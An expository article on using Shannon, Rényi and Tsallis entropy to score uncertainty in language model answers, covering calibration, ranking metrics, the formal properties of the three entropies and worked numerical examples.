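# Shannon, Rényi or Tsallis entropy for measuring uncertainty in language model outputs

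## How uncertainty in language model outputs is scored

A language model can write a false answer as fluently as a true one. Uncertainty quantification methods give an answer a score that is meant to be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. Many of these methods compute the score with an entropy, a formula that measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The usual choice is the entropy that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Two later families, named after Alfréd Rényi and Constantino Tsallis, add an adjustable parameter. Switching from one entropy to another may change which answers a system flags or how much confidence it reports, or it may only put the same information on a different scale.

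Operators use the uncertainty score to decide which answers to show. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Generative Language Models*, a workshop talk, Panov (2025) describes the simplest rule, which is to show answers that score below a threshold and replace the rest with "I don't know". The talk's example uses a threshold of 0.3. The answer "George Orwell" to a question about who wrote *1984* scores 0.12, so the user sees it. The answer "Toronto" to a question about the capital of Canada scores 0.58, so the user sees "I don't know" instead. A threshold can also be used to flag a doubtful statement in a long biography for a person to check.

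In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested eight small open models on function calls, which are structured instructions to run a piece of software. When a request needed several calls and the models had more functions available than the task required, they were right 79% of the time. Withholding the 30% of calls scored as most uncertain raised accuracy on the rest to 86%.

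### From token probabilities to the probability of an answer

A model reads the prompt and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer each time. If the software instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, repeated runs can give different answers, called sampled answers.

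The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write it in their survey of the field:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The product of the token probabilities is the exact probability of the whole answer, even though tokens depend on one another, because each factor is conditional on the tokens before it. Long products shrink towards zero, so practitioners usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, treat this sum as the natural starting measure of confidence in an answer. The surprise of an outcome is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0 for a token with probability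 1 and 2.303 for a token with probability 0.1.

In a simplified example, a model is asked "What is the capital of Canada?" and begins its answer with "Ottawa" (probability 0.5), "It" (0.3) or "Toronto" (0.2). The model stops once it has named a city. After "It", the model always writes "is", and then "Ottawa" with probability 0.8 or "Toronto" with probability 0.2. The answer "It is Ottawa" has probability 0.3 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.24, and "It is Toronto" has probability 0.3 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.06. With the one-word answers at 0.5 and 0.2, the probabilities of the four possible answers add up to 1.

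### Where an entropy can enter

Shannon entropy is the average surprise of an outcome, or minus the sum of p ln p, where an outcome with probability p has a surprise of −ln p. For a fair choice between two outcomes, each has a surprise of 0.693, so the entropy is 0.693. For a 90/10 choice, the likely outcome has a surprise of 0.105 and the unlikely one 2.303, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally probable.

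The formula requires only a list of probabilities that add up to 1. A language model can produce such lists at several levels, four in the Canada example.

| Where the entropy enters | Outcomes and their probabilities | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One token's distribution (here the first) | "Ottawa" 0.5, "It" 0.3, "Toronto" 0.2 | 1.030 |
| The distribution over whole answers | "Ottawa" 0.5, "It is Ottawa" 0.24, "Toronto" 0.2, "It is Toronto" 0.06 | 1.180 |
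| Meaning groups among the answers | Ottawa 0.74, Toronto 0.26 | 0.573 |
| The truth of the claim "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" | true 0.9, false 0.1 | 0.325 |

The first-token entropy counts "It" and "Ottawa" as different outcomes, although "It" mostly leads to the same city. The entropy over whole answers also includes the uncertainty about what follows "It". There are too many possible answers to list in practice, so researchers estimate this entropy by sampling a handful and averaging their negative log probabilities. Grouping the answers by meaning removes about half of the entropy in this example, because much of it came from two ways of saying the same thing. The entropy over these groups is called semantic entropy.

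A claim is one checkable statement within an answer, and it is either true or false. The probability that it is true has to be estimated. One method that Kang and colleagues describe is to ask the model whether its own answer is correct and use the probability it assigns to the token "True". The 0.9 in the table represents such an estimate, and it need not match the 0.74 above it.

Not every user can measure uncertainty at every level. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the frontier models tested on hard agent tasks do not consistently return token probabilities. When these are missing, outside users have to rely on sampled answers or on the confidence the model states in words.

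When token probabilities are available, a long answer yields one score per token, but the system needs one per answer or claim. Pooling combines the token scores into one by taking their sum, mean, minimum, maximum or product. Ye and colleagues compute the surprise of each token in a single greedy answer, then pool the values separately by maximum, mean and sum. The sum equals the negative logarithm of the answer's probability.

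In the toy example, the choice between sum, mean and maximum changes which answer scores as more uncertain. "Toronto" and "It is Toronto" make the same false claim. The first has one token, with a surprise of 1.609, and the second has three, with surprises of 1.204, 0 and 1.609. The longer answer is more uncertain by sum (2.813 against 1.609), less uncertain by mean (0.938 against 1.609) and equally uncertain by maximum. Panov notes that the sum favours short answers and that averaging over length only partly corrects this.

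### Ranking and calibration

The standard measure of how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) calculates it over all pairs of one wrong and one right answer, as the share in which the wrong answer scores higher. Ties conventionally count as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

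AUROC values vary a good deal with the task. For Llama-3 8B, Kang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.799 for semantic entropy on trivia questions and 0.699 on school mathematics problems. Oh and colleagues averaged token entropy over long simulated customer-service sessions and used the average to predict failure. Their AUROCs for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 ranged from 0.468 to 0.664, the lowest of which are no better than chance.

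Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. When a calibrated system gives answers 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and its best value is zero. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width.

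ECE needs a confidence between 0 and 1, and an entropy is not one. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) converts each score u with the formula

confidence = 1 − (u − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

and describes this protocol as standard. Ye and colleagues disagree in practice: they leave the entropy-based methods out of their calibration test altogether, on the ground that these methods do not output probabilities. Theirs is the safer course. The formula gives the most uncertain answer in the test set a confidence of 0 and the least uncertain a confidence of 1, whatever their chances of being right, so the resulting ECE partly measures the conversion. Doubling every entropy changes nothing after this step, whereas squaring every entropy generally does. Two entropies can therefore differ in ECE simply because one is a bent version of the other.

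A score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. On the combined function-calling tasks of Ye and colleagues, the sum of token surprises ranked better than the maximum, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.72. But the maximum was better calibrated, with an error of 0.075 against 0.147 on a smoothed version of ECE. They also describe an extreme case in which a model is right half the time and a method assigns confidence 0.5 to every answer. The ECE is then a perfect 0, but the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

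An example with four answers shows the effect of rescaling. Suppose each answer's score u stands for its chance of error, so confidence is 1 − u, and every u is then replaced with u².

| Answer | Outcome | u | 1 − u | u² | 1 − u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| B | wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| C | right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| D | wrong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

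There are four pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except B against C, so the AUROC is 0.75. Squaring the scores keeps their order, so the AUROC stays the same, but the ECE changes. With two bins split at a confidence of 0.5, the original scores put A and B in the upper bin (average confidence 0.75, accuracy 0.5) and C and D in the lower bin (average confidence 0.25, accuracy 0.5), for an ECE of 0.25. After squaring, C joins the upper bin and the ECE falls to 0.165. This improvement is specific to the numbers in this example, since squaring added no information about which answers were right.

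The same holds for any strictly increasing rescaling of the final score. Ye and colleagues state that, for AUROC and the other ranking measures they use, rescaling changes the appropriate threshold but not which score is preferable. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 flags C and D on the original scale but only D on the squared scale, where lowering the threshold to 0.25 flags both again. Rescaling makes no difference to an operator who flags a fixed share of answers, such as the most uncertain half.

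The guarantee covers only changes to the final score. Ye and colleagues warn that rescaling the model's raw token scores before pooling can reorder answers of different lengths. Switching to a different entropy before pooling may therefore change the ranking, even where the same switch in the final score would not.

Of the 146 papers in Liang and colleagues' survey that test scores against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures. These measures can show that two entropies order answers differently, but they give no evidence about the confidence a user would see.

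### Confident errors

Entropy measures how spread out the model's probability distribution is, so it can be low even when the model's answer is false. If the model gives a false answer a probability of 1, the Shannon, Rényi and Tsallis entropies are all zero, whatever their order. More generally, if two questions produce the same list of probabilities, any formula that uses only those probabilities gives both the same score, even if the model is right on one and wrong on the other.

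Ye and colleagues describe a real case in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrongly added the year 1882 as a parameter in a function call. The model assigned a probability close to 1 to most tokens of the call, and the sampled calls all had the same meaning as the wrong one, so the entropy over meaning groups is zero. Function calls may be especially prone to such confident errors, since the average token probability was 0.97 across their combined function-calling tasks, compared with 0.71 on a set of factual questions.

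A model's internal activations may contain some of the information missing from its outputs. Liang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct from sampled answers and token distributions, with and without the activations. On one set of factual questions, adding the activations raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.965 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and helped most on confident errors. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC rose only from 0.899 to 0.907. Unlike a change of entropy formula, these classifiers require labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

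### Three positions on the choice of entropy

One position is to keep Shannon entropy, mainly for its chain rule. Oh and colleagues value this rule because it gives the uncertainty of a long sequence as the sum of the uncertainties of its steps. Another is to use Rényi or Tsallis entropy and adjust the order, q, which sets how much weight likely outcomes carry relative to unlikely ones. The third is to choose a loss function, which sets how heavily each kind of error is penalized, and then use the entropy that follows from it. Panov shows that if the loss is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the uncertainty of an answer is one minus its probability.

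## Shannon, Rényi and Tsallis entropy defined and compared

The three positions on the choice of entropy concern three formulas:

- Shannon entropy = −Σ p ln p
- Rényi entropy of order q = ln(Σ p^q) / (1 − q)
- Tsallis entropy of order q = (1 − Σ p^q) / (q − 1)

The Rényi and Tsallis formulas both start from Σ p^q, the sum over all outcomes of each probability raised to the power q. They differ only in how they convert that sum into an entropy.

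For the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) at q = 2, the squared probabilities sum to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. The Rényi entropy is −ln 0.54 = 0.616 and the Tsallis entropy is 1 − 0.54 = 0.460. At q = 1/2, the square roots of the probabilities sum to 1.600, so the Rényi entropy is 0.940 and the Tsallis entropy is 1.200. The Shannon entropy is 0.802.

The power q changes how much each outcome contributes to the sum. At q = 2, the most likely outcome contributes 91% and the least likely 2%. At q = 1/2, they contribute 52% and 20%. In *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, Da Costa and Modenesi (2026) describe values of q below 1 as emphasizing rare events and values above 1 as emphasizing frequent ones.

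### Origins

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon looked for a measure of how much choice is involved in selecting one event from a set, or how uncertain the outcome is. He took the name "entropy" from statistical mechanics, where physicists already used a formula of the same form.

Shannon entropy is the ordinary average of the surprises, −ln p. Rényi's *On Measures of Entropy and Information* (1961) generalized this by using an exponential average instead. His method converts each surprise s into e^((1 − q)s), averages the converted values and reverses the conversion. At q = 2 the converted value of a surprise is the probability of the outcome, so the average for the example is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. Reversing the conversion gives −ln 0.54 = 0.616 again. Rényi used logarithms to base 2, which affects only the unit.

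The third formula has two separate origins. *Quantification Method of Classification Processes* (Havrda and Charvát, 1967) introduced a scaled version of it to measure how finely a classification divides a set. Their entropy is (1 − Σ p^q) / (1 − 2^(1 − q)), scaled so that an even split into two classes scores 1. At q = 2 it is twice the Tsallis entropy, which makes it 0.92 for the example distribution. Havrda and Charvát noted that their generalization of Shannon's formula differs from Rényi's.

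Tsallis (1988), in *Possible Generalization of Boltzmann-Gibbs Statistics*, proposed the formula without this scaling 21 years later. He borrowed the quantity p^q from research on multifractals and introduced the new entropy as a postulate. He cited a book by Rényi but not the article by Havrda and Charvát. At any one order, the two versions differ only by a constant positive factor, so they always rank distributions the same way. Sepúveda Fontaine and Amigó (2025), in *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, treat them as equivalent and note that "Tsallis entropy" is the usual name.

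### The limit at q = 1 and other special cases

The Rényi and Tsallis formulas both divide by zero at q = 1, so their values there are limits. To find them, write p^q as p × e^((q − 1) ln p). When q is close to 1 the exponent is small, and e^x is approximately 1 + x for small x. Therefore

p^q ≈ p + (q − 1) p ln p

and, adding over all outcomes,

Σ p^q ≈ 1 + (q − 1) Σ p ln p.

In the Tsallis formula, the 1s cancel, then the factors of q − 1 cancel, leaving −Σ p ln p. The Rényi formula has the same limit because ln(1 + x) is approximately x for small x. At q = 1.01, the example distribution has a Rényi entropy of 0.799 and a Tsallis entropy of 0.796, close to its Shannon entropy of 0.802.

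Several other orders have a simple meaning. The table gives their values for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

| Order | Σ p^q | Rényi | Tsallis | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.099 | 2 | depends only on the number of possible outcomes |
| 1/2 | 1.600 | 0.940 | 1.200 | |
| 1 (limit) | 1 | 0.802 | 0.802 | Shannon entropy |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.616 | 0.460 | collision entropy (Rényi); Gini–Simpson index (Tsallis) |
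| q to infinity | tends to 0 | 0.357 | tends to 0 | min-entropy (Rényi) |

At q = 0, every possible outcome adds 1 to the sum, however unlikely. With n possible outcomes, the Rényi entropy is ln n and the Tsallis entropy is n − 1. Neither would help detect doubtful answers from a model's next-token probabilities, because a standard language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so every next-token distribution would get the same score.

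At q = 2, the sum is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution give the same outcome, called a collision. The collision entropy is minus the logarithm of this probability. The Gini–Simpson index is one minus the collision probability, which is the probability that the two draws differ (46% in the example).

For very large q, the largest probability dominates the sum Σ p^q. If p_max is the largest of n probabilities, the sum lies between p_max^q and n × p_max^q. The Rényi entropy is the logarithm of this sum divided by 1 − q, so the effect of the factor n vanishes as q grows and the entropy approaches −ln p_max. This limit, called the min-entropy, is the surprise of the most likely outcome, which is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 in the example. The Tsallis entropy approaches zero instead, because its formula divides a number no larger than 1 by q − 1. At q = 100, it is about 0.0101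 in the example.

Sepúveda Fontaine and Amigó note that the Rényi entropy of a distribution never rises as the order increases. It stays constant when all outcomes are equally likely. A fair coin therefore has a Rényi entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 at every order, while its Tsallis entropy is 0.828 at q = 1/2 and 0.5 at q = 2.

### Converting one family into the other

At a given order, the Rényi and Tsallis entropies depend on the distribution only through Σ p^q, so one determines the other. Rearranging the Tsallis formula gives

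Σ p^q = 1 + (1 − q) × Tsallis

and substituting this into the Rényi formula gives

Rényi = ln(1 + (1 − q) × Tsallis) / (1 − q).

At q = 2, for example, a Tsallis entropy of 0.460 converts to a Rényi entropy of −ln(1 − 0.460) = 0.616. Tsallis included this conversion in his 1988 article and identified the result as Rényi's entropy.

For a fixed q, the slope of Rényi entropy as a function of Tsallis entropy is 1 / Σ p^q, which is always positive. A distribution with a higher Tsallis entropy than another therefore also has a higher Rényi entropy of the same order, even if the two have different numbers of outcomes.

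When an answer's score is the entropy of a single distribution, such as the one over meaning groups, switching from Rényi to Tsallis entropy of the same order rescales the score but leaves the AUROC unchanged. The formula above also converts a threshold for one entropy into the equivalent threshold for the other. If an experiment finds different AUROCs for the two at the same order, the difference must come from another step, such as pooling, or from numerical error.

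Changing the order, however, can reverse a ranking. By Shannon entropy, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is more uncertain than a fair coin (0.802 against 0.693). At q = 2 it is less uncertain, both by Rényi entropy (0.616 against 0.693) and by Tsallis entropy (0.460 against 0.5). The ranking reverses just above q = 1.5. The coin's two outcomes are equally likely, while the other distribution favours one outcome but has an unlikely third, and a higher order gives that third outcome less weight.

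### Independent parts and ten coin tosses

Two parts A and B are independent if the probability of each pair of outcomes is the product of their separate probabilities. Raising a product to the power q gives the product of the powers, so the sum for the pair is the product of the two separate sums:

Σ p^q for the pair = (Σ p^q for A) × (Σ p^q for B).

The Rényi entropy takes the logarithm of this product, which turns it into a sum. Rényi entropy is therefore additive at every order, as Shannon entropy is. For the Tsallis entropy S, replacing each sum with 1 + (1 − q)S gives

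1 + (1 − q)S(A,B) = (1 + (1 − q)S(A)) × (1 + (1 − q)S(B)).

Multiplying out the right-hand side, subtracting 1 and dividing by 1 − q leaves

S(A,B) = S(A) + S(B) + (1 − q)S(A)S(B).

Furuichi calls this property pseudoadditivity in *Information theoretical properties of Tsallis entropies*. The entropy of the whole is less than the sum of its parts' entropies when q is above 1, because the last term is negative, and greater when q is below 1, because the term is positive.

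We can check the rule at q = 2 with two fair coin tosses. Each toss has a Tsallis entropy of 0.5, so the rule gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the pair. Calculating the entropy directly from the four equally likely outcomes also gives 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75.

The extra term has a large effect when there are many parts. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes.

| Fair tosses | Shannon, and Rényi at any order | Tsallis, q = 2 | Tsallis, q = 1/2 |
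|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.828 |
| 2 | 1.386 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.93 | 0.999 | 62 |
| 20 | 13.86 | 0.999999 | 2,046 |
| Ten single-toss entropies added up | 6.93 | 5 | 8.28 |

For ten tosses of a fair coin, adding up the single-toss Tsallis entropies gives about five times the true value at q = 2 and less than a seventh of it at q = 1/2. At q = 2, the Tsallis entropy is the probability that two draws differ, so it is always below 1. Tsallis showed that for orders above 1, the entropy of equally likely outcomes levels off at 1 / (q − 1) as the number of outcomes grows. For orders of 1 or below, it grows without limit.

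Twenty tosses have higher entropy than ten in every column, but with Tsallis entropy at q = 2, an operator would need a threshold between 0.999 and 0.999999 to separate them.

Physicists often call Tsallis entropy "nonextensive", which da Costa and Modenesi distinguish from "non-additive". Additivity is a property of the formula and concerns independent parts, while extensivity is a property of a particular system. A system's entropy is extensive if it grows in proportion to the number of elements, whether or not those elements are independent.

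### Where each family is concave

An entropy is concave if the entropy of an average of distributions is never below the average of their entropies. Concavity matters to the third position because every entropy that comes from a loss function is concave.

Tsallis entropy is concave at every order q above 0. Because the probabilities add up to 1, it equals the sum of (p − p^q) / (q − 1) over all outcomes. The second derivative of each term is −q × p^(q − 2), which is negative when q is positive, so each term is concave and so is their sum. When q is negative, the second derivative is positive and the entropy is convex, as Tsallis noted.

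Rényi entropy is concave for orders q from 0 to 1 but not in general above 1. This is because the conversion formula makes it an increasing function of Tsallis entropy. For q below 1 the function curves downwards, which preserves the concavity of Tsallis entropy, but for q above 1 it curves upwards, which can make Rényi entropy non-concave.

*Cryptography in the Bounded-Quantum-Storage Model* (2007) gives a counterexample at q = 2 using one certain distribution and one uniform distribution. For the ten coin tosses, suppose one forecaster is certain that all ten will land heads and another considers all 1,024 sequences equally likely. Averaging their forecasts gives ten heads a probability of just over 0.5 and every other sequence about 0.0005.

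| Entropy | Certain forecast | Uniform forecast | Average of the two entropies | Entropy of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0 | 6.931 | 3.466 | 4.155 |
| Rényi, q = 2 | 0 | 6.931 | 3.466 | 1.383 |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.749 |

The averaged forecast has a Rényi entropy of 1.383, below the individual forecasts' average entropy of 3.466, so the Rényi entropy is not concave here. The Tsallis entropy of the same order is concave. *Interpretations of Renyi Entropies And Divergences* describes the choice between the two above q = 1 as a trade-off, in which switching from Rényi to Tsallis restores concavity but loses additivity.

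*Uncertainty and entropies of classical channels* (2025) proves that Rényi entropy is quasi-concave at every order, which is a weaker property than concavity. The entropy of an average of two distributions is therefore never below the smaller of their two entropies. Rényi entropy also never falls when the probabilities become more equal, a property that *Convexity and robustness of the Rényi entropy* (2021) lists as Schur concavity. Shannon entropy and Tsallis entropy of positive order have both properties too.

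### Which axioms lead to which entropy

Shannon required three things of a measure of uncertainty. It should change continuously with the probabilities. For equally likely outcomes, it should increase with their number. If a choice is split into two stages, the total should stay the same when the entropy of the second stage is weighted by the probability that the stage occurs. Shannon proved that only −Σ p ln p, up to a constant factor, meets all three requirements.

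The distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) illustrates the last requirement. The first choice is between the most likely outcome and the other two combined, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If the result is the combined pair, a second choice is made between its two outcomes, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The Shannon entropies of the two choices are 0.611 and 0.637, and 0.611 + 0.3 × 0.637 = 0.802, the entropy of the original distribution.

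Shannon described this theorem as "in no way necessary for the present theory". He thought the real justification of the definition lay in its implications, such as his article's later results on coding messages.

Later authors restated Shannon's requirements as the four Shannon–Khinchin axioms, which Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó set out. The first three require an entropy to be continuous, to be largest when all outcomes are equally likely, and to stay the same when outcomes with probability zero are added. Rényi and Tsallis entropies satisfy all three. The fourth is the two-stage rule, a form of the chain rule, and only Shannon entropy satisfies it.

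Additivity for independent parts cannot replace the fourth axiom. Rényi pointed out that it is a much weaker condition, which his whole family meets. He characterized the family instead by requiring the entropy of a distribution to be a mean of the entropies of its pieces. An ordinary mean gives Shannon entropy, and an exponential mean gives Rényi entropy.

The axioms for the Tsallis form change only the weight in the two-stage rule. Havrda and Charvát multiplied the entropy of the second stage by p^q instead of p, where p is the probability of reaching it. They proved that this rule, together with continuity, their choice of scale and the irrelevance of impossible outcomes, determines their formula uniquely. At q = 2, the two stages in the example have Tsallis entropies of 0.42 and 0.444, and the weight is 0.3² = 0.09. The rule gives 0.42 + 0.09 × 0.444 = 0.46, which matches the value calculated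 directly. Rényi entropy satisfies neither version of the rule. At q = 2, the weight 0.3 gives 0.721 and the weight 0.09 gives 0.598, but the correct value is 0.616.

Such theorems depend on how one defines conditional entropy, the entropy that remains in one part when the other is known. Furuichi averages the remaining entropies with the weights p^q, which do not add up to 1 unless q = 1. The Tsallis entropy of the whole is then the entropy of the first part plus the conditional entropy of the second. *On the uniqueness theorem for pseudo-additive entropies* (Jizba and Korbel, 2018) instead divides the weights by their sum. In the example, this raises the conditional entropy from 0.04 to 0.069, and the chain rule for the same Tsallis entropy then needs an extra term: 0.42 + 0.069 − 0.42 × 0.069 = 0.46.

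Jizba and Korbel show that a chain rule with the extra term does not single out Tsallis entropy unless the method of averaging in the conditional entropy is also fixed. Replacing the ordinary average with a different kind of mean gives other entropies that obey the same rule, such as the Sharma–Mittal entropy. *Generalization of Shannon-Khinchin Axioms to Nonextensive Systems and the Uniqueness Theorem* also derives several entropies from generalized axioms and identifies Tsallis entropy as the simplest.

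The rule for independent parts is weaker still. In Jizba and Korbel's account, Landsberg's entropy, (1 / Σ p^(2 − q) − 1) / (1 − q), also satisfies it. At q = 1/4, both entropies are 0.909 for a fair coin, but for the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) Tsallis entropy is 1.528 and Landsberg's is 0.841. The coin is therefore the less uncertain of the two under Tsallis entropy and the more uncertain under Landsberg's. Someone who wants uncertainty to combine according to the Tsallis rule needs another reason to choose Tsallis entropy, and the choice can affect which answers a system flags.

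### Properties of the three entropies

The Shannon entropy of a whole never exceeds the sum of the entropies of its parts, even when the parts are dependent. Furuichi proves the same for Tsallis entropy at orders of 1 and above, and shows by example that the inequality can fail below 1. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) notes that Rényi entropy does not satisfy it in general.

| Property | Shannon | Rényi | Tsallis |
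|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −Σ p ln p | ln(Σ p^q) / (1 − q) | (1 − Σ p^q) / (q − 1) |
| Value for n equally likely outcomes | ln n | ln n | (n^(1 − q) − 1) / (1 − q) |
| Entropy of two independent parts | sum of the two | sum of the two | S(A) + S(B) + (1 − q)S(A)S(B) |
| Whole never exceeds the sum of its parts, even if dependent | yes | not in general | yes for q ≥ 1, not in general below 1 |
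| Weight of the second stage when a choice is split | p | no fixed weight | p^q |
| Concave | yes | for q from 0 to 1, not in general above 1 | for all q above 0 |
| Never falls as probabilities become more equal | yes | yes | yes for q above 0 |
| Ranking of single distributions | its own | same as Tsallis at the same q | same as Rényi at the same q |

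## The case for keeping Shannon entropy

The main argument for Shannon entropy is that it adds up exactly over the tokens of an answer, even though each token depends on the ones before it. Rényi entropy adds up over independent parts, but the tokens of a sentence are rarely independent. Shannon entropy also equals the expected value of the loss used to pretrain language models, and it can be interpreted as the length of a compressed message.

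### The chain rule for three tokens

Because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, the surprise of a three-token answer x, y, z is the sum of the tokens' surprises:

−ln p(x, y, z) = −ln p(x) − ln p(y | x) − ln p(z | x, y).

The entropy of the answer is the average of this surprise over all possible answers. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms depend on one another, so each term can be averaged separately. The first gives the entropy of the first token. For the second, hold x fixed and average over y, which gives the entropy of the second token after x, and then average over x. The third term works the same way, with x and y held fixed. The result is the chain rule:

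entropy of the answer = entropy of token 1 + expected entropy of token 2 given token 1 + expected entropy of token 3 given tokens 1 and 2.

Jizba and Korbel give the general form, which has one such term for each further variable. Positions after the end of an answer add nothing.

In the Canada example, the first token has an entropy of 1.030. The second adds nothing, because "is" always follows "It". The third has an entropy of 0.500, but only the 30% of answers that begin with "It" reach it, so it adds 0.3 × 0.500 = 0.150. The total is 1.180, which matches the entropy calculated earlier from the four whole answers.

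### Estimating the total from one answer

For a real model, we can estimate the total entropy from a single sampled answer by adding up the entropy of the model's whole next-token distribution at each position. The table compares this estimate with the sum of the chosen tokens' surprises.

| Sampled answer | Probability | Sum of token entropies | Sum of token surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ottawa" | 0.5 | 1.030 | 0.693 |
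| "It is Ottawa" | 0.24 | 1.530 | 1.427 |
| "Toronto" | 0.2 | 1.030 | 1.609 |
| "It is Toronto" | 0.06 | 1.530 | 2.813 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 1.180 | 1.180 |

Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they equal the true entropy on average. The sum of token entropies varies less between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.23 compared with 0.57 for the other estimate. It needs no extra model runs because the model already computes the full next-token distribution.

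*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses this method to estimate the entropy of the next stretch of text and reports very low variance with only two or four samples. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to measuring how far one model's distribution is from another's. Both papers state that the variance cannot exceed that of the simpler estimate. This is true at each position but not always for the total. Suppose a model has four equally likely answers, where one is the single token "A" and the other three begin with "B". Every answer has a total surprise of ln 4 = 1.386, so the simpler estimate is always exact. The token entropies add up to 0.562 for "A" and 1.661 for the others, so their sum varies.

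The estimate also requires an answer sampled from the distribution whose entropy is being measured. Greedy decoding would produce "Ottawa" every time and give 1.030, which leaves out the uncertainty after "It".

The sum of token entropies measures the model's uncertainty about the question more than about the particular answer. "It is Ottawa" and "It is Toronto" both score 1.530, although only one is true. The sum of surprises gives them different scores.

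Rényi entropy can also satisfy an additive chain rule, but only with a different kind of average. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) gives a version that weights the conditional entropies in proportion to p^q and combines them using an exponential mean. Answers are sampled in proportion to p, so a plain average of their summed token entropies generally differs from the Rényi entropy of the whole answer. In the Canada example at q = 2, the plain average is 1.083 and the Rényi entropy of the whole answer is 1.046. Tsallis entropy also has a chain rule with altered weights. The error in the Rényi example is small and does not show that a Rényi score would flag the wrong answers, but it does mean that a sum of token scores no longer has an exact interpretation.

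### The link to the training loss

Pretraining adjusts a language model to lower its log loss, which is the average surprise of the actual next token in a text. The Shannon entropy of the model's next-token probabilities is the expected log loss if the next token really follows those probabilities.

This lets us check the entropy against real text. The model in the Canada example gives its three possible first tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with an entropy of 1.030. Suppose that in real text these tokens appear 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. The model's average log loss is then 0.836, so its entropy overstates the loss by 0.194. The entropy of the real frequencies is 0.639, which is the lowest average loss any model can achieve.

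*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison for long texts. It compares the models' log loss at each position, averaged over 5,000 human-written examples, with their entropy at each position in text they generate. The loss on human text stayed mostly constant or fell slightly, while the entropy per token rose over the course of the generated text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported a similar rise in GPT-2 and an older type of neural network. When an operator scores a long answer, some of the uncertainty in later tokens may therefore come from the model's difficulty in continuing its own text rather than from the question.

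The link to training is weaker for the chat models that most people use. In the 2025 comparison, the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 had lower entropy than the base models but a higher log loss on human text. The tuned models' entropy is still the average surprise under their own probabilities, but further training has moved those probabilities away from the ones that predict text best. Even a perfect predictor of text would sometimes produce false statements, because it would assign high probability to a popular misconception wherever people usually repeat it.

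Other losses lead to other entropies in the same way, so this argument favours Shannon entropy only to the extent that log loss is right for the task.

### Code length

Shannon entropy also sets a limit on compression. Giving shorter labels to likelier outcomes can shorten the average message, but no uniquely decodable code can bring the average below the entropy in bits. Dividing an entropy in natural logarithms by ln 2 converts it to bits, so the four answers about Canada have an entropy of 1.180 / 0.693 = 1.70 bits. Labelling them 0, 10, 110 and 111, from most to least likely, gives an average length of 1.76 bits. Coding many answers together can bring the average per answer closer to the limit.

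Shannon entropy also determines roughly how many outcomes are typical. In a long series of k independent draws, almost all the probability lies on about e^(kH) sequences, where H is the Shannon entropy of one draw. The Canada example therefore has about e^1.180 = 3.25 effective answers, although the model can give four. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (Ferro, Pos and Somazzi, 2025) points out that this count always uses Shannon entropy, even if the distribution was chosen using another entropy.

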